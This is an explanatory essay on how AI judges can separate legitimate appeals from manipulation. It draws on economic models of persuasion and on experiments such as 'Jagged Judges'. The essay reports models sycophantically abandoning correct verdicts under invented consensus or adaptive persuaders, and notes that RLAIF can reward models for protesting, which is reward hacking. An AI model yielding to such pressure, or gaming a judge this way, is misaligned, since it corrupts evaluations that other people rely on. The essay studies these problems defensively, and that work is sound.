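# How an AI judge can tell a legitimate appeal from manipulation by the party it judges

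## What happens when the party being judged argues back

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict or score on someone's work, answer or conduct. Such judges mark student answers, moderate posts on online platforms, rank other AI models and supply the scores used to train new models. They read and write ordinary language, so the person or model being judged can sometimes reply and ask for a different verdict. The judge must then decide whether the reply gives a reason to reconsider or only applies pressure.

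Suppose a student has to prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd whole number n. The student's proof has four lines:

1. Write n as 2k + 1.
2. Then n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).
3. k and k + 1 are consecutive whole numbers, so one of them is even.
4. So k(k + 1) contains a factor of 2, and with the 4 in front that makes 8.

An AI judge marks a student's correct proof wrong, objecting that line 3 assumes k is even when k could be odd. In one reply, the student points out that line 3 makes no such assumption, because if k is odd, then k + 1 is even. In another, the student writes that three professors have read the proof and disagree with the mark.

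Both replies ask for the same thing, and the judge ought to grant it. But if the mark had been right, and line 3 had really read "k is even", the judge could refute the first reply by rereading the line, while the student could still send the second one unchanged. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a stress test of AI judges by researchers at Meta, uses challenges that work like the second reply. One scripted challenge tells the judge that "three independent reviewers all disagree", and the test sends it against both good and bad verdicts.

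An appeal is any attempt by the judged party to have a verdict changed. A legitimate appeal offers a checkable reason to think the verdict was wrong. Manipulation tries to change the verdict by means that would work just as well if the verdict were right. For example, if a student appeals by saying that professors agree with the answer, naming them and attaching their comments on the disputed line makes the appeal legitimate, because the judge then has something to check.

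### Where AI judges work

Developers adopted AI judges largely because human evaluation is costly and hard to scale, according to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. The judge receives an item and explicit criteria, and returns a verdict, a score or a ranking. *LAMUS* (2026), a paper on mining arguments from American court decisions, lists education, the benchmarking of AI systems, legal reasoning and content moderation among the uses. AI judges are also used in scientific peer review. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model trains with the judge's score as its reward, so the judged party is itself a model and the verdicts shape its later behavior.

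Most AI judges probably never receive a reply to their verdicts. *Jagged Judges* describes the usual arrangement as a closed, one-shot classifier that takes in an item and returns a verdict. But a language model can also explain, defend and revise its verdict, and the Meta researchers expect more judges to work this way as AI systems take on longer tasks. Their example is an automated moderation appeal, in which the person whose post was removed, or a language model acting for that person, supplies a counterargument.

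AI judges often make mistakes that justify an appeal. A team led from Cambridge had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities. 张 (2026) reported in *AI与人* that the accuracy of the marks ranged from 35% to 65%, even when the models had the full marking criteria. The models pulled scores towards the middle, taking a few points off an essay that human markers had put at 75 and adding some to one at 50. They also gave higher marks to essays that were long or used a wide vocabulary. A first-class student marked this way has a good case for an appeal, while a weak student has gained from the error and has no reason to mention it. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) put three models through the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and found that the marks another model gave differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

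### Persuasion, manipulation and tone

Much of the literature separates persuasion from manipulation by what the influence does to its target's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the target's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The targets in the paper are people, and the definition is awkward to apply to an AI judge because it is far from clear what bypassing a language model's reasoning would mean.

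The line between legitimate appeal and manipulation is contentious even between people, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) finds problems with each of the main definitions of manipulation. Some philosophers define it as hidden influence, but people notice when they are being nagged or guilt-tripped. Defining it as trickery excludes nagging and peer pressure, which don't have to deceive anyone. Defining it as pressure short of coercion excludes deception that involves no pressure.

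Accounts of manipulation are more useful for judging when they focus on how the influence relates to reasons. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) proposes that an influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective but the speaker did not choose it in order to reveal reasons to the target. One can apply this to a machine without crediting it with intentions, by asking what function a given means of influence has. That matters in RLAIF, where training may favour whatever phrasing raises the judge's score, even though nobody set out to trick the judge.

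The judge can use the same idea as a test by asking whether a tactic would work as well against a correct verdict. The blogger Scott Alexander drew a similar contrast, recorded in LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*. He argued that violence and rhetoric serve either side of a dispute, while logical debate is an asymmetric weapon, stronger in the hands of the side that deserves to win. Alexander limited the claim to ideal conditions and allowed that they may never occur. For an AI judge, the most important condition is being able to check what it is told. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studies AI agents that try to sway one another, lists identifying what the target cannot independently verify as one of the skills that deception requires. The judge can check a claim about line 3 by reading the text, but it has no such way to check a claim about a private conversation with a professor.

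An appeal's wording and emotional tone are poor guides to whether it is manipulative. A student about to lose a scholarship over line 3 of a proof may beg, or write in capitals, and still be right about that line. Another student, whose proof wrongly assumes that k is even, may send four polite paragraphs on the properties of consecutive integers that never address the error. Klenk doubts that software could identify manipulation from wording alone, because a sentence like "you promised to give it to me!" may belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic pictures of smoking's effects are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell the viewer nothing new. In experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently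 predict how much it changed beliefs or behaviour.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, goes further, arguing that a person can manipulate using only good reasons and sound arguments. In one of Gorin's cases, a man who stands to inherit from a devout cousin presents the cousin with the strongest arguments against the existence of God, knowing that loss of faith will lead the cousin to suicide. His purpose makes this manipulation even if every step of the argument is sound. If Gorin is right, inspecting an appeal's content will never catch every manipulator. An AI judge doesn't need to catch them all, because its job is to get the verdict right, and line 3 is just as relevant to the verdict when a student points to it out of pure self-interest or contempt for the judge. Self-interest does make it more likely that the student has left something out, and there are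 formal models of how far a judge should discount an appeal for that reason.

Legitimate appeals can also be mistaken. For example, the student who did write "k is even" might object in good faith that k must be even because n is odd. The judge can test this with n = 3, which gives k = 1. The appeal then fails on a check that the student was entitled to.

### The two errors and who pays for them

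A judge that hears appeals can dismiss a valid one or yield to a manipulative one.

The first error harms the judged party, who is left with a lower mark or a post that stays down. Texas school tests give a sense of scale, although the state says its scoring engine is not generative AI, and humans decide the appeals. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported that thousands of reading results improved after humans rescored the written answers. Schools filed 64,489 requests in the spring of 2026 and more than 13,300 scores went up, roughly one for every five requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). Computers had first graded 58% of the raised answers and humans 42%. Those shares don't show which grader errs more, because that depends on how many of the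 disputed answers each had graded. A higher second score doesn't prove that the first was wrong, but if the rescorers were right, thousands of students would have kept marks that were too low had there been no appeals.

A wrong score can affect more than the student. A separate manual rescoring by the state gave about 27,200 students additional credit, and the A–F accountability grades of 11 districts improved, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026).

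When a judge yields to manipulation, the harm falls mostly on people outside the conversation. Other students' honest marks lose some value, a company picks a model because of a benchmark ranking it did not earn, or a harassing post goes back up. In RLAIF the harm compounds, because a model that gains reward by protesting will learn to protest. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with the judge without doing the task better.

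The people who bear these costs seldom know that an appeal took place, and the party that won it will not complain. An operator who relies on complaints will therefore hear a lot about unfair refusals and almost nothing about unfair concessions. Refusing every appeal would prevent unfair concessions but leave every wrong verdict in place. Dutta and Moharir (2026) argue instead, in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, that judges should remain able to revise their verdicts, and that the difficulty is separating warranted revision from a change of preference caused by the conversation itself.

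### What a flip rate leaves out

A flip is a change of verdict after a challenge. A corrective flip goes from a wrong verdict to the right one, and a corrupting flip goes from the right verdict to a wrong one. To tell them apart, a researcher needs ground truth, meaning an independently known right answer. This is easy to get for the four-line proof but may not exist for a political essay.

One suspected cause of corrupting flips is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person addressing it regardless of the merits of their argument. *Jagged Judges* treats it as a plausible side effect of training models on human preferences. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tests whether the conversational format contributes, by giving a model the same counterargument once as a user's rebuttal and once as one of two answers to compare side by side.

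The flip rate, the share of verdicts that change under challenge, is a poor measure of gullibility because it counts corrections and new errors alike. Suppose two judges each get 80 of 100 verdicts right, then change 20 when all 100 are challenged, so both have a flip rate of 20%. One changes only its wrong verdicts and ends with all 100 right, while the other changes only right verdicts and ends with 60 right.

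The algebra is short. Let p be the share of verdicts that are right before the challenge, c the share of wrong verdicts that the challenge corrects, and d the share of right verdicts that it overturns. With only two possible verdicts:

flip rate = (1 − p)c + pd

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pd

The flip rate counts both corrections of wrong verdicts, which raise accuracy, and reversals of right ones, which lower it. Let p be the share of verdicts that are right before a challenge, c the rate at which the judge corrects its wrong verdicts, and d the rate at which it abandons its right ones. Challenges raise accuracy only if c/d exceeds p/(1 − p). A judge that is right 80% of the time must therefore correct its errors at more than four times the rate at which it abandons its right verdicts. At 95% accuracy, the factor is nineteen. Challenging a good judge indiscriminately thus puts many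 right verdicts at risk to correct a few errors. Real appeals may be more selective, since a student with a sound proof has more reason to object than a student without one, and this would lower p among the verdicts under appeal.

Separate flip rates for right and wrong verdicts can be misleading, as Dutta and Moharir's data show. They challenged two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, always in favour of the answer the judge had rejected, and took human preferences as the ground truth. Of the verdicts the judges changed, 64% had been right, even though the judges gave up a larger share of their wrong verdicts (54%) than of their right ones (45%). This happened because 68% of all the verdicts were right to start with. Out of 100 verdicts, about 31 would change from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right.

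A judge can do well on a count that separates corrective from corrupting flips and still be open to manipulation. If the judge in the opening example restores the student's mark because of the three professors, that is a corrective flip, and its accuracy goes up. But it would also have restored the mark for a proof with a hole in line 3. To find this weakness, a tester would have to make the same appeal to the three professors for a bad proof as well. Akbulut and colleagues draw a related distinction for human targets, treating manipulation as harmful as a process whether or not the outcome is bad.

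## What theory says an interested party's argument is worth

A student who wants a higher mark will often ask for one whether or not the first mark was right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, lets a judge allow for this. In odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds that the verdict was wrong, after hearing the argument = odds before × likelihood ratio

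The likelihood ratio is the chance that the party would make this argument if the verdict was wrong, divided by the chance that it would make it if the verdict was right. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1 and the argument doesn't change the odds that the verdict was wrong. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal neutral, and notes that without extra assumptions the form of a signal has no bearing on how much information it can carry. Even an eloquent appeal is neutral if the party would be equally likely to make it whether the verdict was right or wrong.

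### A citation and a protest

Suppose an AI judge gets 80% of its verdicts right on a history exam, and marks a student wrong on the date of a treaty. Before any appeal, the odds that the verdict was wrong are 1 to 4. The student could say that she revised the topic for weeks and is sure of the date, or she could cite a page of the set textbook, which the judge can look up. The table gives invented but plausible figures for how many students would send each kind of appeal.

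| Appeal | Wrongly marked students who would send it | Rightly marked students who would send it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare protest | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Citation, before the judge looks it up | 70% | 35% | 2 | 33% |
| Citation that supports the student | 60% | 3% | 20 | 83% |
| Citation that does not | 10% | 32% | 0.3 | 7% |

The protest raises the judge's estimate of the chance that the mark is wrong from 20% to 23%, because many students who were marked correctly are just as confident. Most of the citation's value as evidence comes from checking it. If the cited page doesn't say what the student claimed, the judge should be more confident in its verdict than it was before the appeal.

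If both kinds of error are equally bad, the judge should overturn its verdict only when the chance that it was wrong passes one half. A judge that is right 80% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 4 that it was wrong, so it needs an argument with a likelihood ratio above 4. A judge that is right 95% of the time needs a ratio above 19. Only the citation that checks out passes the first threshold, and it barely passes the second.

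Repeating a protest adds almost no evidence. A student who has protested once will probably protest again whether they are right or wrong, so the second protest has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A judge that counted every protest as new evidence with a ratio of 1.2 would give in at the eighth, when the combined ratio reaches about 4.3 (1.2⁸).

The percentages in the table would change, though, if the judge began overturning verdicts because of citations it had not looked up, since more students who had been marked correctly would then supply one. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, and their answers depend on what the interested party can do.

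### When talk is free

A message is cheap talk if the sender can send it without effort or penalty, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose decision affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The sender reveals more when the two sides want similar things.

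In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) works through a version for MIT students that translates easily into marking. Suppose an essay deserves a mark between 0 and 100, every mark is equally likely, and only the student knows which is right. The judge wants to award that mark, and the student wants ten more. For both, the loss grows with the square of the distance between the mark awarded and the mark they want. The judge can't rely on an exact claim, because a student who deserved 50 would say 60. But the student can credibly say whether the essay deserves more or less than 30, and the judge then awards the middle of that range, which is 15 or 65. The claim is credible because a student who deserves exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so students who deserve less prefer 15 and those who deserve more prefer 65. A third range wouldn't fit, because each range must be 40 marks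 wider than the one below it. If the student wanted 25 extra marks, the judge could believe nothing the student said.

Most appeals are in a worse position than this, because the verdict is yes or no and every judged party wants the same one. Wolitzky gives this as a case where no equilibrium conveys any information. If one phrase got more verdicts overturned than any other, every party would use it, including those the judge had treated correctly, and its likelihood ratio would fall to 1. An AI judge should therefore give no weight to an unsupported assertion once parties have learned what works. The ratio for the bare protest stays at 1.2 only while some correctly marked students are too honest or too busy to complain.

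Comparisons are an exception. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, show that a party whose wishes don't depend on the truth can still make credible comparative statements. In Wolitzky's example, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. Saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds, and the seller has no reason to lie about the ranking. Similarly, a student who disputes two marks but can have only one reviewed has a reason to name the stronger case. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are. If question 7 carried slightly more marks than question 4, the student might name question 7 for that reason alone, and the choice would no longer show which case is stronger.

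### When the judge can check what it hears

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) assumes instead that the party can stay silent but cannot lie, because others can verify whatever it says. Milgrom makes the same assumption. In Grossman's example, a seller offers apples in boxes that hold up to 100. A label reading "at least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. Buyers who think this way assume the worst that the label allows, so even an entirely selfish seller does best by stating the true number.

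This gives a judge a reason to treat vagueness as a bad sign. A student who says that a proof follows from "a theorem in the course notes" could have named the theorem. If the student doesn't name it when the judge asks, the judge can reasonably conclude that there isn't one. Grossman makes a similar point about a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can verify this claim, mainly because it isn't detailed enough, but anyone can easily look up the doctor's medical school, class rank and pending malpractice suits. Some true claims are also too difficult to explain. Grossman remarks that explaining a doctor's contribution to ulcer research might take four years of medical training. An AI judge faces the same difficulty when a valid objection rests on mathematics that it cannot follow.

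Checking each item is not enough if the party chooses which items to show. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer therefore has to treat those facts as the best of a larger set.

The example of the three professors from the first section shows how much this matters. Suppose this time that the student attaches their genuine comments, and that each professor independently endorses a sound proof 80% of the time and a flawed one 30% of the time. If the student asked three professors and all three endorsed the proof, the likelihood ratio is (0.8/0.3)³, or about 19. If the student asked ten and attached the three best replies, the judge learns only that at least three of the ten endorsed it. That is almost certain for a sound proof, but it also happens 62% of the time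 for a flawed one, so the ratio drops to 1.6. The comments are identical in both cases, so the judge can't tell what they are worth without knowing how many people the student consulted, which is much harder to verify than the comments.

Full disclosure also depends on the judge knowing that the party has something to disclose. Milgrom calls this an extreme form of verification, since in effect the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Real students may be silent because they don't know why they lost marks. A judge that took every silence as an admission would be unfair to them and would favour parties with a lawyer or a capable AI model to write their appeals.

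Most actual appeals fall between free talk and perfect verification. Kartik's (2009) *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the two as ends of a continuum, and a false citation that the judge may or may not look up falls partway along it. The sceptical judge also does well in some intermediate cases. In Escudé's (2026) *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, a party investigates in secret and has a limited ability to misreport its findings. A maximally sceptical receiver still learns everything the party discovered, but this leaves open how much the party chooses to discover.

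### When the party chooses the test

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the interested party designs the investigation but must report the result honestly. In the paper's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less accurate one that indicates guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it indicates guilt for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, even knowing exactly how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

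The same thing can happen when a company appeals against an AI judge's decision to fail its software. Suppose 80% of the judge's fails are correct and the company can choose the retest. Its best choice is a test that passes every program the judge wrongly failed and a quarter of those it rightly failed. Out of 100 appeals, 20 wrongly failed programs and 20 rightly failed ones pass. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 4, which brings the judge to even odds, and in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model the judge sides with the party when the odds are even. The judge therefore overturns 40 verdicts, 20 of them mistakenly. Its accuracy is still 80%, the same as if it had ignored the appeals, because the 20 errors it corrected offset the 20 it made. The company wins twice as many appeals as it would have with a perfect test.

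Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the party can't do better than this with a rational judge, however it communicates. This result gives a rough test for AI judges. If a judge is right 80% of the time, every party appeals, and the judge overturns more than 40% of its verdicts, then selective evidence can't fully explain the reversals. The judge must be misreading the evidence or giving way to something other than the evidence.

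Making the party announce its test in advance would not solve the problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples include drug trials, whose sponsors submit the design to the regulator before they gather data. This stops a sponsor from changing the design or hiding an awkward result, but it can still announce a weak test. The judge gains more if it, or whoever operates it, chooses the test.

### When a hearing raises accuracy

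The likelihood-ratio test also applies to the judge's own changes of mind. Challenges raise accuracy only if most of the verdicts they change were wrong. As the discussion of flip rates showed, this requires c/d to exceed p/(1 − p), where p is the share of verdicts that were right to begin with, c is the share of wrong verdicts corrected and d is the share of right verdicts spoiled. The threshold is the same as in the history exam, but the evidence is now the judge's change of verdict instead of what the student sent, and c/d is the likelihood ratio of that change.

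A judge with p = 0.8, c = 0.6 and d = 0.2 corrects its errors at three times the rate at which it spoils its right verdicts, yet its accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.76. Out of 100 verdicts, it corrects 12 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 16 of the 80 right ones. To raise its accuracy, it would have to correct more than 80% of its errors or spoil fewer than 15% of its right verdicts, with the other rate unchanged.

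The condition treats overturning a right verdict and leaving a wrong one in place as equally harmful. If the first does three times as much damage, a judge that is right 80% of the time must correct its wrong verdicts at more than twelve times the rate at which it overturns its right ones.

Hearings may also change the quality of the first verdict. Feess and Sarel compare a trial judge who knows an appeals court will review the case to someone deciding how carefully to type with auto-correct on. An operator who relies on appeals to catch mistakes might likewise choose a cheaper model for the first round. That would lower p, and the hearings would then get credit for correcting errors the operator could have avoided.

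Our example judge would do some good if fewer than 75% of the verdicts it reconsidered were right. It can't tell in advance which verdicts to reconsider, but the judged parties may have some idea.

### Why it helps if appealing costs something

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that legal systems let the losing side decide whether to appeal because litigants often have information about whether the court made a mistake. If those with good grounds appeal and the others don't, the higher court reconsiders only a small set of cases, many of them wrongly decided. That can be cheaper than making every trial more accurate.

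The cost of appealing can separate good cases from bad ones. Suppose a reversal is worth £100 to a student, and the judge has the same c and d as before. An appeal is then worth £60 on average to a wrongly marked student and £20 to a rightly marked one. If appealing costs £40 in time and effort, only the wrongly marked students will appeal. Shavell's (1996) *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* gives the general condition that the cost must lie between what an appeal is worth to someone with a bad case and what it is worth to someone with a good one. A fee can raise a cost that is too low into that range, and a subsidy can lower one that is too high.

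Real parties misjudge their chances, so the sorting will be imperfect. Suppose 90% of wrongly judged parties appeal and 20% of rightly judged ones do. Out of 100 verdicts, 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 16 of the 80 right ones are appealed, so 47% of the 34 appealed verdicts were right. The judge corrects 10.8 of them on average and spoils 3.2, which raises accuracy to about 69% among the appealed verdicts and from 80% to 87.6% across all 100. When the judge reconsidered every verdict, with the same rates of correcting wrong verdicts and spoiling right ones, accuracy fell to 76%.

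Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objects that a rational judge would stop appeals from being a sign of error. In the example, 53% of the appealed verdicts were wrong, so a judge could do slightly better than chance by overturning all of them unread. Once parties noticed, those who had been judged correctly would appeal too. Shavell answers that procedural rules should forbid judges to infer anything from the fact that someone appealed. The civil procedure teachers he consulted agreed that it would be unseemly for a judge to cite that fact as a reason. Schwartz replies that a judge would still have an incentive to break the rule once an appeal arrived. An operator may find the rule easier to enforce on an AI judge than on a human one, because the operator could send the disputed line to a fresh copy of the model, mixed in with undisputed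 lines, without saying that anyone appealed.

The filter also fails when software can write and file appeals at no cost. An appeal is still worth £20 on average to a rightly marked student, so everyone appeals. The appealed verdicts are then 80% right, the same as verdicts overall, and the judge's hearings again lower accuracy to 76%. The hearings start to do net harm well before everyone appeals. If 90% of wrongly marked students appeal, the harm starts once more than 67.5% of rightly marked students do too.

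A fee could restore the filter. If filing takes no effort, any fee between £20 and £60 separates the rightly marked students in the example from the wrongly marked ones. A deposit that the operator returns after a successful appeal works over a wider range, between £25 and £150, because a rightly marked student would lose it 80% of the time and a wrongly marked one 40% of the time. Both calculations assume that the students can afford to pay and don't mind the risk, and a poor student with a good case may well not appeal. Schwartz points out that the state can't simply charge more for bad appeals, because it doesn't know which ones are bad.

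Fees also help because people tend to appeal too often, even without software. Shavell (2009), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, explains that people who appeal don't pay the costs of the court or of the other side. About three quarters of American appeals failed when he wrote.

His main proposal was to let parties ask for a cheap preliminary review before a full appeal, as many supreme courts look at a case before agreeing to hear it. In his numerical example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The review sorts cases into those with a 10% chance of reversal and those with a 90% chance. On these figures, a preliminary review is worthwhile once the initial chance of reversal passes about 23%, but above about 69%, going straight to the full appeal is better.

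An AI judge has to test whether the objection in an appeal is true. Checking only the appeal's form, such as whether it identifies a specific error, would take much less work. But software can cite a specific line in every appeal as easily as it can make a general protest, so that check would soon stop working.

### What the economic models take for granted

In most of these models, the judge knows what the party wants and reasons perfectly about how that affects what it says. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine how much depends on this assumption. If the judge is sophisticated and well informed, a single interested party may be enough to bring out the facts. Otherwise, adding a competing party is not generally enough, although strongly opposed interests can reduce how much the judge needs to know. This is part of the case for having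 two AI models debate in front of a judge.

An AI judge is often poorly informed in this sense. It may not know whether an appeal against a moderation decision comes from the person who wrote the post or from software that appeals every removal. It can't see how many drafts the software discarded, which matters for the same reason as the number of professors consulted. It also may not know its own accuracy, so it can't tell whether an argument needs a likelihood ratio of 4 or 19.

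Imperfect checking does even more damage. In the history exam, a citation the judge had looked up had a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose the judge sometimes misreads the page and accepts 30% of the citations that don't support the student. It then accepts a citation from 63% of the wrongly marked students and 12.6% of the rightly marked ones, and the ratio falls to 5, which is still just enough to justify overturning the verdict. Now suppose software also supplies a citation for every student who lacks a good one. The judge accepts 72% of the citations from wrongly marked students and 32% of those from rightly marked ones. The ratio falls to about 2.2, so a citation the judge has looked up and accepted is worth little more than an unchecked one was at the start.

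## Experiments that challenge a verdict without new evidence

The simplest way to test whether pressure changes an AI judge's verdict is to record the verdict, challenge it while keeping everything else the same, and ask the judge for a verdict again. For example, the judge would mark the four-line proof, be told that somebody disagrees, and then mark the same proof again.

The researcher sends the challenge whether the verdict was right or wrong, so receiving it gives the judge no evidence of a mistake (the likelihood ratio is 1). A sensible judge might still change some verdicts, because the challenge makes it reread line 3, where it may notice something it missed.

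The experiment also needs a control, because a language model's output is partly random and a verdict can change when nobody has objected. The usual control is to ask again in neutral terms. Huang and Zhang (2026) use a stricter one in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replay the conversation word for word, deleting only the sentence that applies pressure. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, changed as many as 26% of its answers without that sentence, and a researcher who skipped the control would have attributed those changes to pressure.

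### The "Are you sure?" experiments of 2023

The design goes back to 2023, when several teams began questioning models' answers. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks and challenged every answer. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Accuracy fell by 7 or 8 points when the challenge only asked the model to confirm its answer, and by 23 points when it also expressed disagreement.

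Every model in that experiment changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, but still lost accuracy. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3. But it had initially been right 88% of the time, so the accuracy condition from the previous section required a ratio above 7.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found that they sometimes abandoned right answers even after saying they were highly confident. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In *Ask Again, Then Fail* (2023), one kind of follow-up question lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 2 points on a set of arithmetic problems, but by 24 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning.

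These models, all now old, were defending their own answers. Later studies tested AI judges the same way, including AI referees that received rebuttals without evidence.

### A ladder of challenges

*Jagged Judges* tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as judges. Using material from six datasets, the models decided whether a chatbot's response was safe, whether a text was toxic, whether a human or an AI had written a text, and whether an answer to a political question hedged or refused. Each model used both a two-way scale, such as safe or unsafe, and a scale from 1 to 5, for 14 tasks in all.

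To measure how often verdicts changed without a challenge, the researchers repeated the same request ten times, added a random string of characters that the judge was to ignore, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average across these tests, each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts.

The challenges then grew stronger in steps. The mildest was only a question about whether the judge was sure. Others gave an argument for the opposite verdict, attributed such an argument to an invented expert, or presented three arguments as the work of three independent reviewers, also invented, who all disagreed with the judge. A further condition rotated through these four. In the strongest, a second language model read the judge's instructions and the whole conversation, and wrote each new message to fit what the judge had just said.

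Most of these challenges contain arguments. But other models had written arguments in advance for both sides of every item, and the judge received whichever one opposed its verdict. It would have received an opposing argument whichever verdict it gave, so only the argument's content could give it a reason to reconsider.

The table gives the average share of verdicts that changed after one challenge and after ten.

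| Challenge | Two-way scale, one challenge | Two-way scale, ten | Five-point scale, one challenge | Five-point scale, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Claimed expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Invented consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Rotation of these four | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
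| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

*Jagged Judges* gives headline figures of 25–71% for scripted challenges and 62–91% for the persuader, which are higher than most of these. The range for scripted challenges matches the results for invented consensus on two-way scales, from 25% for toxicity to 71% for spotting AI-written text. Other scripted challenges changed far fewer verdicts, and on one five-point safety task a counterargument changed only 2%. In the persuader's range, an item counts as flipped if any of three persuader models succeeded, so the table's 54.5% and 44.5% are closer to what a judge would face from a single opponent.

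The researchers also chose borderline items because they expected verdicts on easy ones to barely change. When they repeated one two-way safety task on an unfiltered sample, invented consensus changed 16% of verdicts instead of 29%, and a counterargument changed 13% instead of 18%. An operator with a normal mix of cases should therefore expect fewer flips from scripted pressure than the table suggests. The persuader, however, succeeded on about 70% of both the unfiltered and the hard sample, again counting a success by any of the three models.

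Consistency under repetition was a poor guide to how a judge would respond to pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts under trivial variations, the lowest share of the nine judges, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Across all the challenges and tasks, Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts and GPT-5 kept 42%.

Part of that gap may come from whether the judges reasoned at length before replying. The three that kept their verdicts most often, Grok-4.1 Reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were the only ones that did. The researchers left this feature off for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Grok-4.1 without reasoning kept 65% of its verdicts, which suggests that reasoning helps, although a comparison of one pair of models is weak evidence.

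Persuaders' success also depended on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70% of the verdicts when the judge was the same model, and 47% when the judge came from another company. This would matter if a student could find out which model marks the exam and use that model to write the appeal. The pattern doesn't hold for every model. Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed only 19% of its own verdicts, perhaps because it was the hardest judge to persuade.

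### Why invented consensus works

A single false claim of consensus changed more verdicts than a single use of any other challenge. Repeating the claim changed more verdicts until about the fourth turn, while the milder scripted tactics changed almost no more after the second. In 13 of the 14 tasks, rotating through all four tactics changed fewer verdicts than repeating the claim of consensus. Only the adaptive persuader continued to change verdicts through all ten turns.

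The judge received three arguments in the consensus condition and one in the expert condition, so the extra arguments might explain the difference. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small open models the answers of six invented peers, without any arguments. When the peers were split, with three of the six giving the right answer, the models abandoned 15.6% of their own right answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, this rose to 62.9%. Agreement alone can evidently make a model abandon many of its right answers, at least when the model is small and the questions are multiple-choice.

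Unanimous peers helped much less when they were right. They raised the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues note that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and that a bare answer gives the model little help in correcting them. The effect also varied widely between models. When six peers were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4%.

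Deferring to several independent reviewers can be reasonable, as the example of the three professors showed, but the judges in these experiments deferred to reviewers whose existence they could not check.

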